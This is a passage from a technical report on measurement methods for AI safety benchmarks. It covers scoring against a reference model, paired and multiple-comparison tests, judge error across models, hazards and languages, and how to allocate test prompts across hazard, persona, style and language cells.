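The reference combines the two best-scoring systems with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard, and for the overall score, it takes the worse of their two results. At least two such systems can therefore always earn a Good or better.

Dividing two models' scores by the same reference score does not change their order, but unequal cells can still shift the grades. Suppose a model has an unsafe rate of 3% with typical users and 1% with malicious users on every hazard, while the reference has a rate of 1% with both.

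| Weights | Model's score | Ratio to reference | Grade on the AILuminate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5 prompt counts for hate | 1.05% | 1.05 | Good |
| v0.5 prompt counts for child sexual exploitation | 1.70% | 1.70 | Fair |
| Equal | 2.0% | 2.0 | Fair |

The repeated hate templates alone would improve the model's grade for hate. On v0.5's scale, a ratio of 1.05 is "moderate" risk and 2.0 is "moderate-high". AILuminate's quotas largely prevent this problem between its two personas.

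Even equal prompt counts do not give each cell equal influence on a ratio. Writing *r* for the reference's rate in a cell,

ratio = Σ *w* × *p* / Σ *w* × *r* = Σ *v* × (*p*/*r*), where *v* = *w* × *r* / Σ *w* × *r*.

The overall ratio is an average of the cell ratios, with more weight on cells where the reference is less safe. If both cells have the same number of prompts and the reference's unsafe rate is 0.5% with typical users and 4% with malicious users, the typical-user cell gets 11% of the weight and the malicious-user cell gets 89%. A model could then be three times as unsafe as the reference with typical users, match it with malicious users, and still have an overall ratio of only 1.22. An analyst who cares about both personas should publish a ratio for each.

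A model's grade can fall over time even if its responses don't change, because the grade depends on a reference that Ghosh and colleagues expect to improve. For example, a model with an unsafe rate of 2% would fall from Good to Fair if the reference's rate dropped from 2% to 1%. Any comparison over time should therefore include the unsafe rates and the version of the reference.

### Worst-category grades

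In v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues set a model's overall grade to its worst grade on any hazard, so the overall grade can't separate many pairs of models. A model graded "high risk" on one hazard and "low risk" on the other six ties with a model graded "high risk" on all seven.

The overall grade under this rule also depends on how many hazard categories there are and how precisely each is measured. Suppose a model's true grade is the same for every hazard, and each measured grade has an independent 5% chance of being too low. The overall grade will then be too low 30% of the time with seven hazards and 46% with 12. Such errors are more frequent when cells contain few observations.

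Two worst-category grades are comparable only if both models were tested on the same hazards. Otherwise, a model with no results on its weakest hazard would get the better grade. When two models tie, the hazard grades and unsafe rates show where they differ.

### Testing differences between models

Shared prompts also make a comparison more precise. Some prompts draw unsafe responses from nearly every model, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt removes this shared effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the mean difference as the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

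Suppose that, of 1,000 independent prompts, model A responds unsafely to 30 and model B to 45, and that both respond unsafely to 25. The models then disagree on only 25 prompts, five where A alone was unsafe and 20 where B alone was.

| Method | Difference (A − B) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the prompts as two separate sets | −1.5 points | 0.85 points | −3.2 to +0.2 |
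| Pairing results by prompt | −1.5 points | 0.50 points | −2.5 to −0.5 |

Only the paired analysis shows that A is safer. For a weighted score, the analyst calculates the variance of the paired differences in each cell, divides it by the number of prompts in that cell, multiplies by the square of the cell's weight, *w*², and sums the results across cells.

Most leaderboards compare more than two models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, sets out a procedure for this, published in August 2026:

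1. Give every model the same questions and test once whether any of the models differ. A repeated-measures analysis of variance does this after removing each question's difficulty. The Friedman test, which uses ranks, is a useful check when results are yes or no.
2. If that test finds a difference, fit a mixed model with a fixed effect for each AI model and random effects for clusters of questions and for questions within clusters.
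3. Calculate each AI model's marginal mean, which is its average predicted score, and estimate the differences between pairs.
4. Correct for the number of pairs. The Bonferroni method divides the usual 5% cutoff by that number. The Holm method applies this cutoff to the smallest p-value, then a slightly looser one to the next, and stops at the first failure.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters because each added comparison is another chance of a false result. In simulations with four equally good models and 400 questions, at least one of the six uncorrected pairwise tests showed a false difference 19.2% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

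Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. In the mixed model, two of those three were still significant, and the third narrowly missed the cutoff (p = 0.0034 against 0.0033). When a difference is that close to the cutoff, a ranking claim depends on which reasonable method the analyst chose.

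With an effect for subject alone, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30.

This mixed model needs two more terms when a harm benchmark has unequal cells. The first is an interaction between AI model and cell. The mixed model assumes that the gap between two AI models is the same in every cluster, and this interaction lets the gap vary between cells. The analyst can then calculate marginal means with the chosen weights. The second is an interaction between AI model and seed, which accounts for seeds on which one AI model is unusually weak.

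Rare unsafe responses can make such a model hard to fit. Mandujano Reyes found that the software sometimes estimated no clustering in simulated yes-or-no data that had some. Resampling avoids this problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with their paraphrases. For a harm benchmark, the analyst can resample whole seeds within each cell and recalculate the difference each time. Resampling within cells keeps the cell weights close to their intended values.

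*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes an easily copied check that compares two samples of responses from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. If this comparison often produces "significant" results, the standard errors are too small. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalence. A claim that two models are equally safe needs this threshold because a test with few prompts can miss even a large difference.

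The 13 models in v0.5 form 78 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00064 for each overall comparison. Testing every pair on all seven hazards would take 546 comparisons. When exploring that many, an analyst can limit the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of making even one false finding. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to do this for its main tests, and labels its separate analyses of individual benchmarks, including one safety benchmark, as exploratory.

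### Evaluator error that varies by model and cell

Two models can have identical prompts, weights and numbers of responses and still get incomparable scores, because the evaluator may judge one of them more accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. If a model's true unsafe rate is π, the evaluator detects a share *t* of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, the measured rate is on average

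*t* × π + *f* × (1 − π).

In one example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the evaluator misses more unsafe responses from one system and wrongly flags more safe responses from the other. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

False alarms matter most when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose models A and B both respond unsafely 2% of the time, and the evaluator detects 90% of each model's unsafe responses. If it wrongly flags 1% of A's safe responses and 3% of B's, their measured unsafe rates are 2.8% and 4.7%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

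If *t* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured difference in a cell is the true difference multiplied by (*t* − *f*). The order within the cell is correct, but the evaluator in effect changes the cell's weight. In the earlier example, A's rates are 1% for typical users and 6% for malicious ones, B's are 2% and 4%, and the cells have equal weights, so B is truly safer by half a point. If *t* − *f* is 0.9 for typical users and 0.4 for malicious ones, the measured difference is ½ × 0.9 × (−1) + ½ × 0.4 × 2 = −0.05 points, and A appears slightly safer.

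Shared error does not cancel out of a ratio either. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's evaluator to miss few unsafe responses, at the expense of many false alarms, and they argue that the same bias in the reference score substantially reduces the effect on grades. The reduced effect can still change a grade. If the evaluator flags 90% of unsafe responses (*t*) and 2% of safe ones (*f*), true rates of 3% for a model and 1% for the reference become 4.6% and 2.9%. The ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.6, and the model's grade improves from Poor to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the error band around a result can span several grades.

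In some tests, the effect of the evaluator's instructions **varies widely by hazard**. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 wordings of these instructions on six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of responses judged harmful differed between the strictest and most lenient wordings by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, 5.4 for misinformation and 3.5 for cybercrime. For harassment, the evaluator found no harmful responses under any wording.

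Copyright makes up a quarter of those requests, so a swing that large moves a pooled score by about ten points. A benchmark with fewer copyright prompts would have more stable scores. The wording also affected rankings. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly all wordings, so wording matters most for models with similar scores.

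In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge one model's responses, first in English and then in translation. The judges were generally more consistent on violence and similar crimes than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

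Their results also show why a high rate of agreement can mislead. One judge, Command A, gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time for the advice and related prompts. But it scored only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was low because nearly all its verdicts were the same.

How often an automated evaluator agrees with human labels can vary by language, which affects any benchmark that compares languages or averages over them. In the multilingual joint testing exercise, Vij and colleagues compared the automated evaluator's labels with human ones. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% or less.

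The most common cause was that the evaluator often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. Languages in which models often respond this way will therefore look safer than they are. So will a model that usually opens with a warning, even if every model answers the same prompts.

In a check of 400 labelled responses from *IndicSafe*, 33 unsafe ones had been labelled safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. Many multilingual studies give less detail than this for each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that relied on an evaluator's track record in English or reported a single agreement figure for several languages combined.

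Human labels make a correction possible. Rearranging the formula above gives

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For the two models measured at 2.8% and 4.7%, this correction recovers a rate of 2% for both. The analyst has to estimate *t* and *f* separately for each model, and for each hazard or language in which their values may differ. When unsafe responses are rare, an error of one percentage point in *f* can change the corrected rate by about as much as the rate itself. If there are too few human labels for a reliable correction, they are better used to check the responses on which the two models' labels differ, since only those affect the measured difference. That check will miss errors the evaluator made on both models' responses to the same prompt.

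### Conditions for common comparisons

| Comparison wanted | Condition needed | What to report if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' overall scores | Same prompts, weights, number of attempts and evaluator, with similar evaluator error for both | The difference on shared prompts, the share of prompts dropped, and human-checked results |
| Which model is safer under any weights | One model has the lower rate in every filled cell | The cell differences and, for two cells, the crossover weight |
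| Two models when a cell is empty for both | A lead too large for the missing cell to reverse | The difference over filled cells, and the gap in the missing cell that would reverse it |
| Two models attacked with adapted prompts | Same harmful goals, budget of attempts and definition of success | Separate results, each with its attack method and number of attempts |
| Two models' relative grades | Same reference version, prompts and weights | The unsafe rates, and a separate ratio for each persona |
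| Two models' worst-category grades | Same hazards tested with similar precision | The grade and unsafe rate for each hazard |
| A ranking of several models | Paired analysis that allows for seeds and the number of comparisons | Groups of models that the data cannot separate |
| Two hazards for one model | Same personas, weights and kinds of request, with similar evaluator error | Rates for the personas that both hazards share, with the evaluator's error for each hazard |
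| Two languages for one model | Matched prompts, with evaluator accuracy checked in each language | Human-labelled rates on the matched prompts |
| Scores from two benchmark versions | Both models tested on the same version | The two results separately, with no claim of improvement |

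## Allocating prompts across combinations in a new version

A new benchmark version with 12 hazards, three personas, five styles and ten languages has 12 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 1,800 cells. Putting 20 prompts in each takes 36,000 prompts, and a model that answers all 20 safely could still have an unsafe rate as high as 14% in that cell. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 299 prompts per cell, or about 538,000 in total.

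Builders can fill every cell of a smaller design, but each cell may still have few prompts. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) crossed 14 harm categories with six styles and five persuasion techniques. They put 15 prompts in each of the 420 cells, 6,300 in all, and confirmed 55 unsafe responses from a pre-release version of the model. At least 365 cells therefore had no confirmed unsafe response, so the test could not rank them. The equal counts were more useful for comparing categories. The category of controversial topics and politics had 29 unsafe responses to 450 prompts (6.4%), compared with 0.4% for the other 13 categories together. The program that wrote the prompts balances these three factors automatically, and *ASTRAL* (2025), the paper that introduced it, suggests language as a possible fourth. At 15 prompts per cell, ten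 languages would have raised the total to 63,000.

Since no realistic budget gives a precise rate in every cell, builders have to decide what the prompts are for. Four decisions, in this order, settle most of the design:

1. Strike out the structural gaps.
2. Name the scores that the benchmark will publish, with their weights.
3. Set a minimum number of independent seeds for each cell.
4. Allocate the remaining prompts to suit the published scores.

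### Gaps, scores and minimum seeds

Striking out structural gaps usually removes few cells. If the builders decide that the vulnerable persona is out of scope for two hazards, the design loses 100 of its 1,800 cells. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) excluded senseless combinations, such as a type of food at a car repair shop, from their test for in-car navigation. They excluded nothing from their test for harmful requests, because they saw no clear conflicts that they could remove without introducing bias. The calculations below keep all 1,800 cells.

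Specifying which scores to report has a much larger effect, because a score that averages over many cells can be precise even when each cell contains few prompts.

| Published score | Number of scores | Prompts behind each | 95% upper limit if none is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 12 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Hazard and language | 120 | 300 | 1% |
| Hazard, language and persona | 360 | 100 | 3% |
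| Full cell | 1,800 | 20 | 14% |

These limits assume independent prompts. With 36,000 of them, the builders can reasonably promise a score for each hazard in each language, but not for each full cell.

Setting a minimum number of seeds per cell reduces the risk of missing a serious failure. If a model responds unsafely to a quarter of the possible seeds in a cell, 11 independent seeds give a 95% chance of at least one unsafe response. If it responds unsafely to a tenth, 29 seeds are needed for the same chance. A minimum of 11 uses 19,800 of the 36,000 prompts. A minimum of 29 would need 52,200, so the builders would have to settle for a lower minimum or leave some cells empty.

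Rewordings of a seed should not count towards this minimum, but they can still reveal failures. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned harmful requests into templates with blanks, then filled the blanks in up to five ways. Testing only one version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe response. To make seeds countable later, builders can require suppliers who generate prompts from a seed to submit the template and an explanation, a rule that Ghosh and colleagues describe for AILuminate.

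### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Equal allocation gives every cell the same number of prompts and suits comparisons between cells. Proportional allocation follows each cell's share of real requests, so the pooled score is also the usage-weighted score. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall score for a fixed number of prompts. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) sets out, it makes a group's sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation. For a benchmark with chosen weights and yes-or-no results, that means

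prompts in a cell ∝ *w* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

If two equally weighted cells have expected unsafe rates of 0.5% for typical users and 4% for malicious users, their standard deviations are 0.0705 and 0.1960. The typical cell therefore gets 0.0705 / (0.0705 + 0.1960), or about 26% of the prompts, and the malicious cell gets 74%. The table shows the standard errors for different allocations of 1,000 independent prompts. The usage-weighted score assumes that 10% of users are malicious.

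| Allocation | Typical | Malicious | Error of equal-weight score | Error of usage-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.47 points | 0.30 points |
| Proportional to usage | 900 | 100 | 0.99 points | 0.29 points |
| Neyman, equal weights | 265 | 735 | 0.42 points | 0.40 points |
| Neyman, usage weights | 764 | 236 | 0.65 points | 0.26 points |

Equal allocation is fairly close to the best choice in both columns, though it is the best in neither. It would need about 1,220 prompts to match Neyman allocation for the equal-weight score. Proportional allocation barely reduces the error of the usage-weighted score and doubles the error of the equal-weight score.

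With only two cells, the Neyman split for equal weights also gives the most precise difference between them. Equal counts are still safer for comparing many cells, because the builders don't know the rates in advance. Neyman allocation also gives the fewest prompts to the cells that the builders believe are safest, even though confirming that belief takes many clean responses. The upper limit on the typical user's rate is 1.1% with 265 clean responses and 0.6% with 500.

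The rule depends on rates that nobody has measured yet. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a pilot that samples each question equally, followed by Neyman allocation of the remaining budget. Small pilots work badly when unsafe responses are rare. A cell with a true unsafe rate of 4% has a 44% chance of producing no unsafe responses in 20 prompts. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would give it no more prompts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than equal allocation.

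The o3-mini tests show how misleading a pilot can be. Arrieta and colleagues also ran an earlier set of prompts made in the same way, with three per cell, or 90 per category. It produced three unsafe responses on child abuse, two on politics, and none in seven of the 14 categories. If they had used it as a pilot with equal category weights, Neyman allocation would have given child abuse 17% of the next set, politics 14%, and those seven categories no prompts. In the larger set, child abuse had no unsafe responses to 450 prompts, politics had 29, and the seven categories had seven in total. The news events in the prompts had changed between the two sets, so chance may not explain all of the difference, but the builders of a new version face the same kind of change.

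Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, soften the rule by adding 0.75 to each group's standard deviation, which they estimate from a smaller model's answers. They also take at least one item from every group. A yes-or-no result cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so no group gets more than 1.67 times as many items as another of the same size, apart from rounding. In the example above, the split would be 46% to 54%. On tests of knowledge and image understanding, the method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with simple random sampling, though part of the saving came from how they grouped the questions. Savings on a harm benchmark could be quite different.

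For most new versions, the sensible plan is to give every cell the minimum number of prompts, then divide the rest equally among the cells within each published score. If results from an earlier version show that the same cells vary more across several models, the builders can move a moderate number of prompts to those cells. Unequal counts do not bias the score as long as the analyst uses the cell weights chosen at the start instead of pooling the prompts.

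### Leaving cells out on purpose

Leaving some cells empty makes sense when each cell has a fixed cost, such as finding a writer who knows both the hazard and the language, or when the budget can't cover the minimum number of prompts in every cell. It doesn't make a hazard score more precise, because the score is based on 3,000 prompts whether they fill 150 cells or 50.

A fractional factorial design leaves out cells in a pattern that keeps chosen effects separable. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used one to study five changes to a small language model. Each change could be on or off, which makes 32 combinations, and Sengupta trained models for the 16 that had an odd number of changes switched on. These 16 are enough to separate the five main effects and the ten pairwise interactions from one another, a property called resolution V.

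The drawback is aliasing, which means that results from the chosen cells cannot separate certain effects. In this design, the main effect of G cannot be separated from the four-way interaction of M, S, E and H, nor the interaction of G and M from that of S, E and H. Sengupta trained each chosen combination twice, which measured chance variation but did not remove the aliasing. This makes the result for G, an extra gate inside the model, hard to interpret. Its estimated average effect on prediction error was close to zero (+0.0018), although adding G alone to the basic model had reduced the error by 0.019. The gate may do little once other changes are present, or the estimate may combine two larger effects that cancel out.

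The new benchmark could use a similar pattern. Its builders would number the levels of each factor from 0, add the three numbers for each combination of hazard, style and language, and use the remainder after dividing by 3 to assign the persona. This fills 600 of the 1,800 cells, with 60 prompts in each. Every persona then appears in 20 cells for each language, 40 for each style, and 16 or 17 for each hazard. Main effects can still be separated from pairwise interactions, but part of the interaction between hazard and persona is aliased with part of the interaction between style and language, so builders who expect both interactions to matter need more cells.

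Constraints can make such patterns impossible. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) covers experiments in which every run must include the same number of optional features. A harm benchmark might have this constraint if it used seven stylistic devices, such as slang or misspellings, and put exactly three in each prompt to keep the wording natural. Of the 35 possible combinations, seven can be chosen so that each device appears three times and each pair of devices appears together once.

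Adding an eighth combination makes exact balance impossible, because 24 uses do not divide evenly among seven devices. A nearly balanced design keeps the counts as equal as possible, so three devices appear four times, the other four appear three times, and only three pairs repeat. Xie and colleagues search for such designs with an algorithm that swaps one feature for another within a run and keeps the swaps that improve the design. Because every prompt has exactly three devices, the results can show which devices raise the unsafe rate more than others, but not what the rate would be without any devices, which could be measured by adding some plain prompts.

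### Covering arrays

A covering array only has to include every pair of levels from different factors at least once, or every triple in a stronger version. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which six tests cover all pairs of levels for ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 combinations. The new benchmark needs at least 120 prompts to cover all pairs, because 12 hazards and ten languages make 120 pairs and each prompt covers only one of them. Covering all triples takes at least 12 × 10 × 5 = 600 prompts, and the 600-cell pattern above happens to include every triple.

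Forbidden combinations make the smallest array much harder to find. Serra and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. A benchmark builder can accept a few extra prompts instead.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset. If all combinations count as valid, MLCommons v0.5 covers 144 of its 151 pairs (95%) but only 182 of its 273 triples (67%). Builders who report coverage should therefore say whether they mean pairs or triples.

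Covering arrays come from software testing, where a faulty combination often fails every time, but language models are less predictable. If a model responds unsafely to 30% of fraud prompts in Swahili, a single prompt for that pair will miss the problem 70% of the time. Ten prompts for each of the 120 combinations would reduce that to 3%. Even then, an array is suited to finding failures rather than estimating their rates, because most cells in the full design stay empty and the rest have too few prompts.

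Evidence on how well arrays find failures is mixed. Sorokin and colleagues compared random prompts, a design based on four-way combinations, and ASTRAL's balanced prompts on six models. The three methods found similar numbers of failures on most models. A guided search, which repeatedly recombined features of the most successful prompts, had on average 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative, but the random and four-way prompts found a wider variety of failures on several weaker models. The search drew unsafe responses from GPT-5-Chat with 27% of its prompts. This is not a typical unsafe rate, because the search kept choosing prompts that resembled earlier successes. Builders should store such prompts separately from those used for scores.

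Wan and Wang (2026) measured what reduced test suites miss in *M3-Test*. They asked models questions about images, degraded the image, the question or both, and tested all 400 joint conditions for each of 1,500 questions. For two Qwen models, they first selected the questions that passed every test with only one kind of degradation. The models failed at least one joint condition on 26% to 29% of these questions, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests. Even among the questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed another condition.

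| First 25 joint tests for each question | Share of vulnerable questions found (two Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% to 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest degradations first | 65% to 68% |
| Conditions where other models had failed most | About 80% |

The covering array did better than random choice, but knowledge of earlier failures helped much more. Wan and Wang tested whether answers were correct rather than whether they were harmful, so the percentages may not apply to a harm benchmark. The result still supports using an array to guarantee basic coverage and then adding prompts where earlier models failed. Getting that history takes little extra work only if somebody has already tested those models on the full set of conditions.

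### Translating one set of seeds

Translating the same seeds into all ten languages is the easiest way to balance a multilingual benchmark, and it lets an analyst compare languages prompt by prompt. But each hazard's 3,000 prompts would then come from only 300 independent seeds.

Translation can also go wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers rated 945 pairs of prompts and found notable or worse problems in 11%, including 40 pairs that were poor or unintelligible. They also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually large safety gaps between languages. Twelve had a cultural or conceptual gap that checking the wording alone would not have caught, such as a racial slur specific to the United States or a reference to the FBI.

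Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of local content more directly. They translated their templates into 59 languages and filled the blanks with either generic harmful terms or local groups, institutions and events, keeping the rest of the wording fixed. The two versions drew unsafe responses about equally often. But fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded with either version succeeded with both, and about 45% of those that succeeded with only one version did so with the local one. A benchmark that only translates its prompts could therefore report a similar average rate of unsafe responses but miss many failures that occur only with local content.

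Local prompts are harder to match across languages. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that a local name can make a request more severe than the original. In its work on Asia-Pacific languages, MLCommons is also adapting the hazard categories to each region. This should make the tests more relevant, but "hate" scores in two languages may then measure somewhat different things.

A mixed design keeps most of both advantages. Of the 20 prompts in each cell, 13 could come from shared seeds and 7 from local writers. Each hazard would then have 195 shared seeds and 1,050 local ones, compared with 300 seeds under full translation. Analysts would compare languages on the shared prompts only and report the local results separately.

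### What to publish

A new version should come with five things, all of which the builders can release even if the prompts are confidential:

- **The cell table:** the number of prompts in every cell, including zeros, and each model's scored and unsafe responses.
- **Seed counts:** the number of independent seeds in each cell, and which cells share seeds through translation or templates.
- **Causes of gaps:** the reason for every empty cell, with structural gaps fixed before testing.
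- **Weights:** the weight of each cell in each published score, and the population or purpose it represents.
- **A second weighting:** every main score recalculated with another reasonable set of weights, such as usage weights beside equal ones.
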